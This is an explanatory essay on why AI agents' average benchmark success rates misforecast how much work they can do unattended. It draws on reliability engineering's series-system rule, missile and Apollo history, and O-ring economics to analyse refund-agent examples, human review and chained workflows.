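# Why average task success may misforecast how much autonomy AI agents can be trusted with

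## What a success rate measures and what unattended work requires

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using software tools and reading the results before it chooses what to do next. Agents repair code, search the web, fill in forms and answer customers. Developers and researchers usually rate them by the share of test tasks they complete, and people deciding how much work to hand over often start from that figure. But completing a test task is different from doing a job that nobody checks. For example, a shop that lets an agent pay out money needs to know how the agent will handle requests that no employee will review.

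Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses a narrower definition that excludes simple chatbots. The model must direct the work itself, recognise when it has finished, and be able to stop and hand control back to a person.

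OpenAI's guide lists refund approval among the jobs that suit an agent. To handle a refund request, the agent looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy, calculates the amount, pays it, records the payment and notifies the customer. Each of these is a step, meaning one action or decision. The whole refund is a task, which someone can mark right or wrong at the end. A workflow is a chain of steps or tasks whose result depends on all of them. A single refund is therefore a small workflow, and a month of refunds that must match the shop's accounts is a large one.

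### How a benchmark arrives at a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for customer service. Its retail part has 115 tasks and a mock database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the rules allow only the return or only the exchange, the customer will take whichever saves more money. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the single correct final state (the bottle returned, nothing else changed) and that the agent told the customer the two relevant sums. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

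This marking is fast and objective, but it mainly checks the final result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. The refund example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses stricter marking, which checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the payment under a limit, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns. An agent that skips the identity check would fail this test but pass the first one.

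*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that the average success rate comes from averaging twice. Several attempts at one task give a pass rate for that task, and the mean of those rates across all tasks is the average success rate, which researchers also call pass@1. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and passes 900 times out of 1,000, for an average of 90%. It may have passed 90 tasks every time and the other ten never, or it may have passed every task nine times out of ten. If the test allows only one attempt per task, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe as the usual practice in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the two cases look alike even in the raw results, with 90 passes and ten failures.

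### Who checks, and when

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person checks or approves it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. An agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, however capable it is, while a weak agent can have a great deal if its job is narrow and simple. For example, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve each action by default but can switch to automatic approval without changing the model.

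Three levels of autonomy matter for the refund agent. Under step approval, a clerk confirms each action before the agent takes it. Under final review, the agent prepares the whole refund and a clerk releases the payment. When unattended, the agent pays the refund without anyone checking it first.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales of autonomy back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues use five levels, from the user as "operator", who directs everything, to "observer", who can only watch. These scales describe the user's role during the work. For judging a success rate, it is more useful to ask whether a person can stop the agent's mistakes before they take effect. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction. In their view, an agent with a 90% success rate can be a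 helpful assistant and still be unfit to work alone if it fails unpredictably on the other 10% of its tasks.

### Two agents that both score 90%

That judgement depends heavily on the word "unpredictably". Two refund agents could each get 900 of 1,000 requests right and pay the wrong sum on the other 100. The patterned agent fails on every request where the customer paid partly with a gift card, and on no others. The erratic agent has a one in ten chance of failing on any request, and nothing about the request indicates whether it will fail.

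The shop can see from the order whether a gift card was involved. It sends those 100 requests to a clerk and lets the patterned agent pay the other 900 unattended. With the erratic agent it has no such option, because a clerk who takes 100 requests at random will meet only about ten of the bad ones. If the clerk never errs, the expected results per 1,000 requests are these:

| Requests a clerk handles | Wrong refunds left, patterned agent | Wrong refunds left, erratic agent |
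|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 500 | 0 | 50 |
| 900 | 0 | 10 |

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, give the general formula. Let *c* be the share of cases that take effect without review, *a* the success rate among those cases, and *h* the success rate of the cases that go to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

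If the shop sends gift-card orders to a clerk, *c* is 0.9 and *a* is 1 for the patterned agent. If the clerk is right 95% of the time, R is 99.5%. For the erratic agent, *a* stays at 0.9 whichever cases the shop holds back, so with the same clerk R is at most 95%, which it reaches only if the clerk handles everything. A shop that requires 99% can therefore leave nine tenths of its refunds to the patterned agent but none to the erratic one.

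The pattern is useful only if somebody can recognise it in time. If the patterned agent failed exactly when the customer was lying about the damage, its failures would be just as regular, but the shop could not use that regularity at the moment of payment. (Its engineers might still find and fix the fault, which is one reason Rabanser and colleagues prefer failures that recur on the same kinds of request.) The shop can check the erratic agent by having it work out every refund twice before paying and sending the case to a clerk when the answers differ. About 18% of requests would then go to the clerk and at most 1% would go through wrong, provided that the errors are independent. The same check would not help with the patterned agent, which would make the same mistake twice.

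Real agents fall somewhere between the two, and measurements show that they differ. Chatrath and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also stated how confident it was, and the least confident answers went to human review. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Despite their nearly equal success rates, the two systems differed by almost ten percentage points in the share of cases they could handle without review. That gap matters more than the exact shares, because the study assumed a success rate for the human reviewers instead of observing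 them, and 76% is a low target for medical work.

### What a forecaster infers from the average

Anyone who uses a 90% success rate on test tasks to decide how much work an agent can do unattended makes three inferences: from short tasks to long ones, from one run to every run, and from the test to real use.

Length matters because people usually want to delegate a whole job, such as running a returns desk, rather than a single refund. On a returns desk, a refund that the agent records wrongly on Monday causes errors in Friday's accounts. If every step had to come out right, the reliabilities of the steps would multiply and long chains would fail often. They need not fail often if the agent notices and repairs its own mistakes. A score on short tasks does not show which of these will happen. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) defines an agent's "time horizon" as the length of task, in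 skilled human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. It warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and checking is hard.

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. This is easy to overlook because a conventional program usually does the same thing when given the same input. Rabanser and colleagues describe an imaginary airline agent that receives the same refund query five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and refuses it twice. A test with one attempt would record whichever answer came up. To measure consistent success, researchers report pass^k, the share of tasks on which all *k* repeated attempts succeed.

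An average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent's average is 35%. If the proportions are reversed, the same agent averages 65%. Running the test more often does not help if its mix is wrong. Repeated attempts also add less certainty than they seem to. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of about 7 percentage points for performance on the wider population of tasks. Treating all 400 attempts as independent would have suggested 2.5.

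Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. METR says its own test tasks, for example, are self-contained and need little background knowledge. That would make scores too high, but errors that make them too low are also common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that bugs in a test can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise manage. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier checks had found errors in the other 24, and the agents' measured accuracy rose markedly on the clean set. Anthropic reports that in a later version of the same benchmark, its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

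METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon of the best models, then about 110 minutes, had doubled roughly every seven months. It projected that within five years AI systems would be capable of automating many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carried over to real software work. This forecast combines an inference from short tasks to long ones, based on the trend, with an inference from tests to real use, which it states as a condition. A reader who takes "capable of automating" to mean "safe to leave alone" adds a third inference, about repeated runs, which the data don't support because they concern success half the time.

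### Failing to finish and doing damage

The refund agent can score 0 because it failed to find the order, stopped and passed the request to a clerk, or because it paid the wrong customer. Most success rates count these as the same failure, and some production measures favour an agent that continues without asking. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an agent that asks more questions appears to have a lower success rate, whether or not the questions were warranted.

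The distinction affects whether an agent that scores 90% can work unattended. If the patterned agent stopped at every gift-card order and called for a clerk, it would still score 90%, but the shop could leave it alone with all 1,000 requests, without sorting them first, and it would make no wrong payments.

Only some steps in a task can do damage. OpenAI's guide recommends rating each tool by whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether its effects are reversible, and how much money is at stake. Looking up an order does no harm by itself, and a wrong amount does none until the agent pays it, so a check just before payment can turn a harmful error into a delay. Notifying the customer is also hard to undo, and Anthropic counts an email to a customer as an irreversible action. Rabanser and colleagues examined full records of τ-bench conversations as well as final results, and found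 that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested. The newest models committed far fewer violations, and severe ones were rare. The researchers still left safety out of their combined reliability score, arguing that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, even though the harm from one such failure can outweigh many successes.

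The average can still be useful. As Rabanser and colleagues concede, an agent that succeeded at everything would also be consistent and could justifiably be fully confident. Even an average well short of perfect could be a good guide if the properties it leaves out improved with it. Whether they do is an empirical question. When an agent's average success rate rises, how much more work can people leave to it unattended, and for which kinds of work does the average overstate or understate that amount?

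## Theory from reliability engineering: chains that need every step

Reliability engineers predict how often a machine will work from how often each of its parts works. They call a machine a series system if it fails whenever any one part fails. A workflow is a series system if every step has to come out right and no later step repairs a wrong one.

### Multiplying the steps

In a workflow of two steps, the chance that both come out right is the chance that the first does, times the chance that the second does once the first has. Ghosh (1965), in *A General Study of Reliability in Design*, gives this as the theorem of compound probability and applies it to a device with two components. Each further step adds one more factor, so for *n* steps

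R = p1 × p2 × ... × pn.

R is the probability that the whole workflow succeeds. Each *p* is a step's reliability, the probability that the step is done correctly given that all the earlier ones were. With the *p*s defined this way, the rule is exact for any series system, even if the steps aren't independent. When someone instead tests each step separately and multiplies the results, the answer is right only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at the others neither more nor less likely.

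The refund agent takes six steps, from looking up the order to notifying the customer. If its reliability at each step is 98%, about 89% of its refunds come out right from start to finish, which leaves 11 faulty refunds in every 100. Longer chains do much worse:

| Steps | Success at 95% per step | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step | Per-step reliability needed for 99% success |
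|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 99.999% |

A run of 20 steps at 95% reliability per step has about the same chance of finishing without an error as 100 steps at 99% or 1,000 steps at 99.9%. The expected number of errors per run is one in each case, which puts that chance close to 1/*e*, or 37%.

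The per-step reliability needed to reach a target reliability R over *n* steps is the *n*th root of the target, p = R^(1/n). When failures are rare, this is nearly the same as dividing the tolerable failure rate equally among the steps. If a 100-step workflow may fail 1% of the time, each step may fail about 0.01% of the time. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step would have to make a hundred times fewer errors to reach that level, but its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one percentage point.

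### From failed missiles to the moon

Accounts of the rule's origin disagree. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, write that Germany's first ten V-1 missiles, developed during the Second World War, all failed despite their high-quality parts. In their account, the team then brought in Robert Lusser as a consultant, and he derived the product rule to explain the failures. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, traces the discovery to tests of the V-2 rocket. The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, by a journalist who interviewed Lusser in the mid-1950s, describes Lusser as the engineer who built the V-1.

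Multiplying probabilities was not new, but the missile engineers had been using the wrong model of their machine. Kopp notes that the product rule replaced a "weak link" model, in which a system is as reliable as its least reliable part. The engineers reportedly also tried averaging the reliability of the parts. This was even less accurate, because the weak-link estimate was already too high and an average is never lower than its lowest value.

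*Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952) gives firmer figures. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works about 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. The paper also calculates how often each component may fail if the whole missile is to fail 5% of the time, roughly the rate people accepted in piloted aircraft. The limit is 1% for a missile with five major components and 0.1% for one with 50. The V-2 had about 30,000 parts and worked in 75% to 80% of its combat firings. If every part had been essential and equally reliable, each could have failed only about once in 100,000 firings.

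Lusser moved to the United States in 1948 and later ran the reliability section at the army's rocket centre in Huntsville, Alabama. In the mid-1950s, according to the journalist's later article in *The American Spectator*, he said that people could never go to the moon because too much could go wrong. The arithmetic seems to support him. NASA's *Reliability and Training* reports that the Apollo command and service modules had about two million functional parts. If each part had a one-in-a-million chance of failing and every part had to work, only 14% of flights would have succeeded.

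The first five crewed Apollo flights, the last of which landed on the moon, all met their objectives despite a total of 116 anomalies, which Low lists in *What Made Apollo a Success?* The designers had given many components backups. The spacecraft had three fuel cells, for example, and any one of them could have brought it home. Low gives even more credit to testing. About 5% of components that engineers had otherwise judged ready to install failed a vibration test, and 10% failed a thermal test. Lusser's formula was correct, but the spacecraft did not need every one of its two million parts to work, and its builders could find many of the bad ones before launch.

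But some parts of a spacecraft have no backup. The space shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of foam struck its wing during launch. The American Spectator treats the loss as an instance of Lusser's law.

### When some steps are harder than others

Suppose a test report gives only the average reliability of an agent's steps. Using that average for every *p* in the formula gives an answer that is too high, unless all the steps happen to be equally reliable. Two steps are enough to see why. If their average is *m*, and one lies *d* above it and the other *d* below, their product is

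(m + d) × (m − d) = m² − d².

This is less than m², and the shortfall grows with the gap between the two steps' success rates. In a longer chain, moving any two rates closer together without changing their sum also raises the product, so for a given average the product is highest when all the rates are equal. The chain's true success rate is therefore never above the average raised to the power *n*.

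For example, a returns workflow might have nine routine steps that each succeed 99.9% of the time and one hard step that succeeds 50% of the time, in which the agent judges from a photograph whether a parcel was damaged in transit. The average success rate per step is 94.9%, and ten steps at that rate would all succeed 59% of the time. The workflow's actual success rate is 0.999⁹ × 0.5, or about 50%.

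The difference in the forecast is modest here, but the average also does not show which step to give to a person. Making all nine routine steps perfect would raise the workflow's success rate by less than half a percentage point. If a clerk who is right 95% of the time judged the photographs, the success rate would rise to 94%, and the agent could still do the other nine steps alone. An average over logged actions can be particularly uninformative. If an agent makes fifty look-ups for every payment, its average almost entirely measures how well it looks things up.

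### Repeating one task and combining different ones

When an agent repeats the same task, using the average has the opposite effect and makes the forecast too low. For example, an agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks in a test and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half has an average success rate of 90%. Based on that average, its chance of succeeding ten times in a row would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. But if it attempts each task ten times, it succeeds every time on all of the tasks in the first half and about 11% of those in the second, so its pass^10 is about 55%.

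The average misleads here because the failures fall on the same tasks. A hard task that has already failed once cannot spoil the record of an easy one by failing again. When a workflow combines different tasks and needs all of them, the hard tasks do spoil the result for the easy ones. The same agent can therefore have three different success rates over ten pieces of work:

| Work given to the agent | Chance that all ten come out right |
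|---|---|
| One task picked at random, done ten times | 55% |
| Ten tasks, each picked at random | 35% |
| Five easy tasks and five hard ones | 33% |

Raising the average to the tenth power is correct only when the ten tasks are picked independently at random. The result is slightly too high for five tasks of each kind, for the same reason as in the returns workflow, and much too low for ten repeats of one task.

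This also separates the two refund agents that each score 90%. The patterned agent, which fails only on gift-card orders, would get all ten repeats right on 90% of requests. The erratic agent, which can fail on any request, would get all ten right on 35%. Yet if the shop needs every refund in a random batch of ten to be right, both agents succeed 35% of the time. The patterned agent's consistency helps with such a batch only if the shop removes the gift-card orders first.

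### When steps fail together

The steps of a single run share the same instructions, so if the agent misunderstands them at the start, many steps may go wrong together. PTC's *Product Rule*, a reference page from an engineering software company, describes a mechanical equivalent. Two equally strong parts receive the same shock during transport, and a shock that breaks one will probably break the other. If both parts have to work, the pair is then more reliable than the product rule predicts, because coinciding failures ruin one device instead of two.

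The effect can be very large. Take a workflow of 20 steps in which each step, counted separately, comes out right in 95% of runs. Suppose that a shared cause spoils every step in some runs, and that in the remaining runs the steps fail independently, at whatever rate keeps each step's overall figure at 95%:

| Share of runs that the shared cause spoils | Share of runs in which all 20 steps succeed |
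|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 2% | 53% |
| 4% | 78% |
| 5% | 95% |

Someone who saw only the step scores could not tell which row applied. The series rule still holds in every row if each *p* is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. When the shared cause spoils 4% of runs, the first step succeeds 95% of the time. Its success shows that the shared cause is absent, so each later step succeeds about 99% of the time, and the product over all 20 steps is 78%. The hazard rate (the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) therefore drops after the first step.

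Failures can also overlap less than they would by chance. If each of the 20 steps failed in a different 5% of runs, every run would fail. This could happen to some degree if an agent had a fixed amount of time, so that taking care at one step left less time for the next, though shared causes of failure seem more likely. However much the failures overlap, R can't be higher than the reliability of the weakest step. The missile engineers' weak-link model therefore described the best possible case, in which the other parts fail only when the weakest part fails too.

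But backups help less when they can fail for the same reason as the system they back up. Carhart considers a missile guidance system that works 75% of the time. If a missile has two such systems and can steer with either, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1/4 × 1/4, so the pair is 94% reliable. If whatever disables one always disables the other, the pair is 75% reliable, the same as a single system. Similarly, if an agent misreads a shop's refund policy and then checks its calculation against the same misreading, the check won't catch the mistake. Shared errors like this limit what retries and voting can achieve.

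### Which workflows are chains

Some work comes close to a pure series system. A bank transfer needs the right payee, amount and currency. In the customer-service test by Yao and colleagues, an otherwise perfect exchange scores 0 if a single item is wrong.

Other work can tolerate some errors. Carhart writes that, in general, the same system becomes less reliable when the limits on acceptable performance become narrower. Suppose an agent records 1,000 refunds a month, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others. If the accounts must balance exactly, the agent succeeds in 37% of months. If the shop can tolerate up to three wrong entries a month, the same agent with the same error rate succeeds in 98% of months.

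Parallel routes also help. An agent that can find an order by its number or by the customer's email address fails only if both searches fail. But routes that look separate may depend on one shared part. Kopp's example is the P-38, an American fighter of the Second World War with two engines but a generator on only one. If that engine stopped, the pilot had to rely on the battery to control its propeller, and once the battery ran down, the aircraft crashed. Fitting a second generator solved the problem. Two agents that check each other's refunds have this weakness if both read the same out-of-date price list.

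Errors that an agent repairs in time do not break the chain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adopts an older distinction between a fault (the cause), an error (the wrong state it produces) and a failure (a result that violates what the task required). If an agent sends a badly formed command, sees the error message and corrects it, it has made an error but not failed. An agent that gets 95% of steps right at first and repairs nine tenths of its errors before they matter has an effective reliability of 99.5% per step. Over 20 steps, it succeeds 90% of the time instead of 36%.

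It is harder to say how many steps a workflow has when the agent can repair its mistakes. As Wang and colleagues point out, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. If each operation is 95% reliable, multiplying across all 80 predicts success less than 2% of the time, because the calculation counts every mistake the agent later fixed as a failure of the whole task.

Agents can fail to repair an error even when the evidence is in front of them. Wang and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to fix the error in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed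 again. Restoring an earlier state also can't undo a payment or recall an email, and the restarted agent may pay a second time. These figures depend on one model's reading of the records. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents make mistakes, fix them and succeed.

### What to measure before multiplying

The figure of 37% for 100 steps at 99% reliability assumes that every step is essential, that no error can be repaired, and that 99% is the right per-step reliability for the work in question. The last assumption is harder to satisfy for software than for hardware. Kopp argues that statistical models of hardware failure do not apply to software, where a fault can lie dormant for years until particular conditions trigger it. An agent's reliability at a step likewise depends on which cases it encounters.

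Even hardware can perform very differently outside the setting where it was first measured. After the war, Americans fired 68 captured V-2s from a test range. Even with help from German technical staff, only 32 succeeded, a rate of 47%, which Carhart contrasts with the 75% the Germans had achieved in combat.

Anyone applying the series rule to an agent therefore has to find out which steps can spoil the result and how reliable the agent is at each one on the cases it will face. Each measurement should start from a point where the earlier steps have succeeded, and should count an error as a failure only if neither the agent nor a later check corrects it before it does harm.

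For long workflows this takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a step fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Testing the whole workflow takes no more steps. About 300 flawless runs of a 100-step workflow, also 30,000 steps, support a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence. These runs reflect both the errors the agent repairs and the causes that make several steps fail together, so the tester does not have to assume that the steps are independent. The runs themselves must be independent of one another and typical of the intended work.

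Whole runs are less useful for finding the weak step. Engineers established the cause of only six of the 36 failed American V-2 firings, partly because they could seldom recover the missile. An agent's log is still available after a failure, so a tester can find the first unrepaired error in each failed run and use the same data to estimate the reliability of the steps and of the whole workflow.

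## Theory from economics: O-ring production and weak links

After a tester finds the weak step in a workflow, a firm still has to decide how much fixing it is worth, whom to assign to each step, and how long a workflow to attempt. Economists have studied these decisions by multiplying the success probabilities of the steps, as reliability engineers do.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) begins with the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because cold weather at launch made one of them, the O-rings (rubber seals between joined parts), malfunction. Kremer also notes that garments with slight flaws sell at half price and that a company with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing.

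### Qualities that multiply

In Kremer's model, a product requires *n* tasks, each with its own worker. Expected output is

E(y) = k^a × (q1 × q2 × ... × qn) × n × B.

*k* is the amount of capital, such as machinery, and the exponent *a* determines how much extra capital adds to output. *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone worked perfectly. Each *q* is a worker's quality at one task, meaning the average share of the product's full value that remains after the worker does that task. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently of one another.

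A *q* of 0.95 can describe different workers. One does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. Another always leaves the product with 95% of its value. A third works perfectly half the time and otherwise reduces the value to 90%. Kremer can treat them alike because the firms in the model care only about expected output. But a strict pass-or-fail test would give the three success rates of 95%, 0% and 50%, though only the first ever ruins a product.

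Because the qualities multiply, improving one task raises output more when the others are done well. Suppose a returns desk has five tasks and a better agent would raise the quality of the fifth from 0.90 to 0.99. If the other four each have a quality of 0.99, the desk's output rises from 86% of its maximum to 95%. If they each have a quality of 0.80, it rises only from 37% to 41%. Likewise, replacing a clerk who does the fifth task at 0.99 with an agent that does it at 0.90 lowers output more than twice as much in the first case as in the second.

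Kremer concludes that skilled workers will end up working together. Suppose two firms have two tasks each and hire four workers between them, two with a quality of 0.9 and two with 0.6. The firms' combined output is 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08 if each hires one of each kind, but 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 if one firm hires both of the better workers.

In Kremer's model, a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones. He gives chefs, advertising copywriters and quarterbacks as examples. The firm can repeat the whole production process, but it will only get more products of the same quality. Running a thousand copies of an agent has the same limitation unless someone can pick out the good results.

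### Late mistakes and longer chains

In one variant of the model, the tasks happen in order and workers can spot a spoiled item before they spend more effort on it. Kremer illustrates this with Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. Later mistakes destroy more valuable material, so the best workers take the later stages. A firm that mixes people and agents has a similar reason to put its most reliable worker near the end.

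Kremer also lets firms choose how many tasks to attempt. A more complex product is worth more per task, though with diminishing gains, and has more places to go wrong. The best *n* satisfies

−log(q) = B′(n) / B(n).

The firm adds tasks until the proportional gain in value from one more task equals the proportional loss from one more chance of error. Suppose the value per task grows with the square root of the number of tasks. The best number of tasks is then about 10 when *q* is 0.95, 50 when it is 0.99 and 500 when it is 0.999. If *q* is the chance of doing a task right, about 60% of products come out undamaged in each case. The firm uses every gain in reliability to attempt longer work, so its failure rate stays the same. People who lengthen an agent's workflows as the agent improves could also find that their failure rate doesn't fall.

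The number of tasks in such a calculation depends on how one divides the work. Kremer notes that a waiter's work could be counted as one task with a quality of 0.97, or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting payment) with a quality of about 0.99 each.

### When a machine takes over part of a job

In Kremer's model, workers have a fixed quality at each task. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead give each worker a fixed amount of time to divide among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the freed time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

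For example, suppose an employee spends two hours on each of four tasks and achieves a quality of 0.80 on each, for a combined quality of 0.41. A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 0.75. If the freed time raises the employee's quality on the other three to 0.85, the combined quality rises to 0.46, even though the machine does its task worse than the employee did. Much of the benefit would disappear if the employee had to spend the freed time checking the machine.

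Automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may therefore automate several tasks at once, even when the machines improve smoothly.

Economists often estimate a job's exposure to AI by adding up the exposure of its tasks. If AI could do three quarters of the tasks, this method may imply that three quarters of the work will disappear. Gans and Goldfarb's third conclusion is that such indices overstate how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on one another, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can take greater care over strategy. Two jobs with the same average exposure can also differ greatly, depending on whether the exposure falls on a few tasks or on all of them.

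The effect on employment still depends on demand. Gans acknowledges that lawyers with 90% of their work automated might have less to do, in which case firms would need fewer of them. The argument shows that average exposure is a poor forecast of job losses when tasks are complements, but not that those losses will be small.

### Why a firm may give AI a step that people do better

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can make sense to give AI a step it is weak at, even though such steps have so far looked like a reason to keep a person involved.

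In their model, a workflow is a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A person can do a step by hand, or can instruct an AI system and check its output, repeating this until the output is right. If one attempt takes the person a time *t* and succeeds with probability *q*, the average time is *t*/*q*. The firm can also let the AI run several consecutive steps, with the person checking only the last one. An attempt at such a chain succeeds only if every step does, so the average time is

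t(last step) / (q1 × q2 × ... × qr).

For example, an AI might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, while a data scientist checks only the report. The model assumes that this check takes the same time no matter how many steps came before it, and that the AI's work adds no cost.

Demirer and colleagues give a numerical example with three steps. The last column here follows from their formula:

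| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Average time using AI for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 units of time in total. If AI instead runs all three as a chain, only 26% of its attempts succeed, so it needs about four attempts on average. Checking each attempt takes the person 4 units of time, for a total of 15.6. The arrangement that takes the least time therefore gives AI a step that it fails 70% of the time and that a person working alone would finish nearly twice as fast.

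The reason is the first step, which the AI does reliably. Checking its output there takes as long as doing the work, so using AI saves nothing on that step unless the firm can skip the check. It can skip the check only if the AI continues through the second step to the third, where checking is quick. Without the saving on the first step, the firm would keep a person on the second until the AI's success rate there reached about 43%.

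The order of the steps matters too. In another example, AI succeeds 70% of the time at two steps of a workflow and 30% of the time at the other two, so its average success rate is 50% whatever the order. If the easy and hard steps alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI and costs 28 units. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the AI can run them as a chain, and the cost falls to 24.2 units.

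Small improvements in AI can have large effects near a threshold. Demirer and colleagues consider a hard step followed by a final, easy step. AI success at both depends on a single measure of AI quality. Below a quality of 0.5, the firm uses no AI. From 0.5 to about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easy step. Above that, it uses AI for both, although the AI still fails at the hard step more than half the time.

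### What the chain model assumes about checking

These results assume that the check catches every failure. In the three-step chain, the person sees almost three bad attempts for every good one. If the check misses one bad attempt in 20, about 13% of accepted results will be wrong. If the AI does only the third step and the person does the first two perfectly, the same check leaves about 0.6% of accepted results wrong. Having the AI do all three steps is cheaper, but it would produce more than 20 times as many undetected errors.

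The model also assumes that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. This is true of the erratic refund agent but not of the patterned one, which would fail on the same gift-card orders again. Suppose attempts at the three-step chain succeed on the same 26% of cases every time. The person's best option is then to try once and complete the failures by hand, at an average cost of about 33 units. That is well above the 15.6 units it costs when each attempt has a fresh chance, and not far below the 39 units it costs to do everything by hand.

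Finally, a failed attempt in the model wastes only the time the person spends on it. This assumption fits a draft report better than a chain of steps that sends payments before anyone checks the result.

### Evidence from how people use AI

Demirer and colleagues tested whether AI use follows the patterns their model predicts. They used O*NET, an American database that lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters had judged which tasks were exposed to AI, meaning that a language model could at least halve the time they take without loss of quality. Data from millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude showed which tasks people actually use AI for. O*NET does not give the order of the tasks, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini put them in sequence. They also used a catalogue of 13,482 business process steps in 525 groups, for which practitioners had recorded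 the order.

The first prediction was that AI-run steps would appear next to one another. They did so more often than in 1,000 random rearrangements of the data, but the sequences of consecutive AI-run steps were short, averaging 1.45 steps in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes.

The second was that people would be more likely to use AI for a step if they also used it for the neighbouring steps. Demirer and colleagues compared 10,708 O*NET tasks, grouping similar tasks that appear in different occupations. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI when an adjacent task was too. The figure fell to between 4 and 6 points once they accounted for differences between occupation families or task types. After these adjustments, AI use on tasks two places away made almost no difference.

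The third prediction was that people would use less AI where exposed steps are scattered through a workflow. The two datasets gave different results. Among business processes with similar exposure, a one-standard-deviation increase in scattering was associated with a drop of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps that people use AI for. In O*NET, the estimates were between −0.01 and −0.09, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero. They suggest that the order of steps is more accurate in the business data. But those data also have a weakness, because the researchers had to assign AI use by matching each step to the most similar O*NET task, and only 4% of steps were assigned any.

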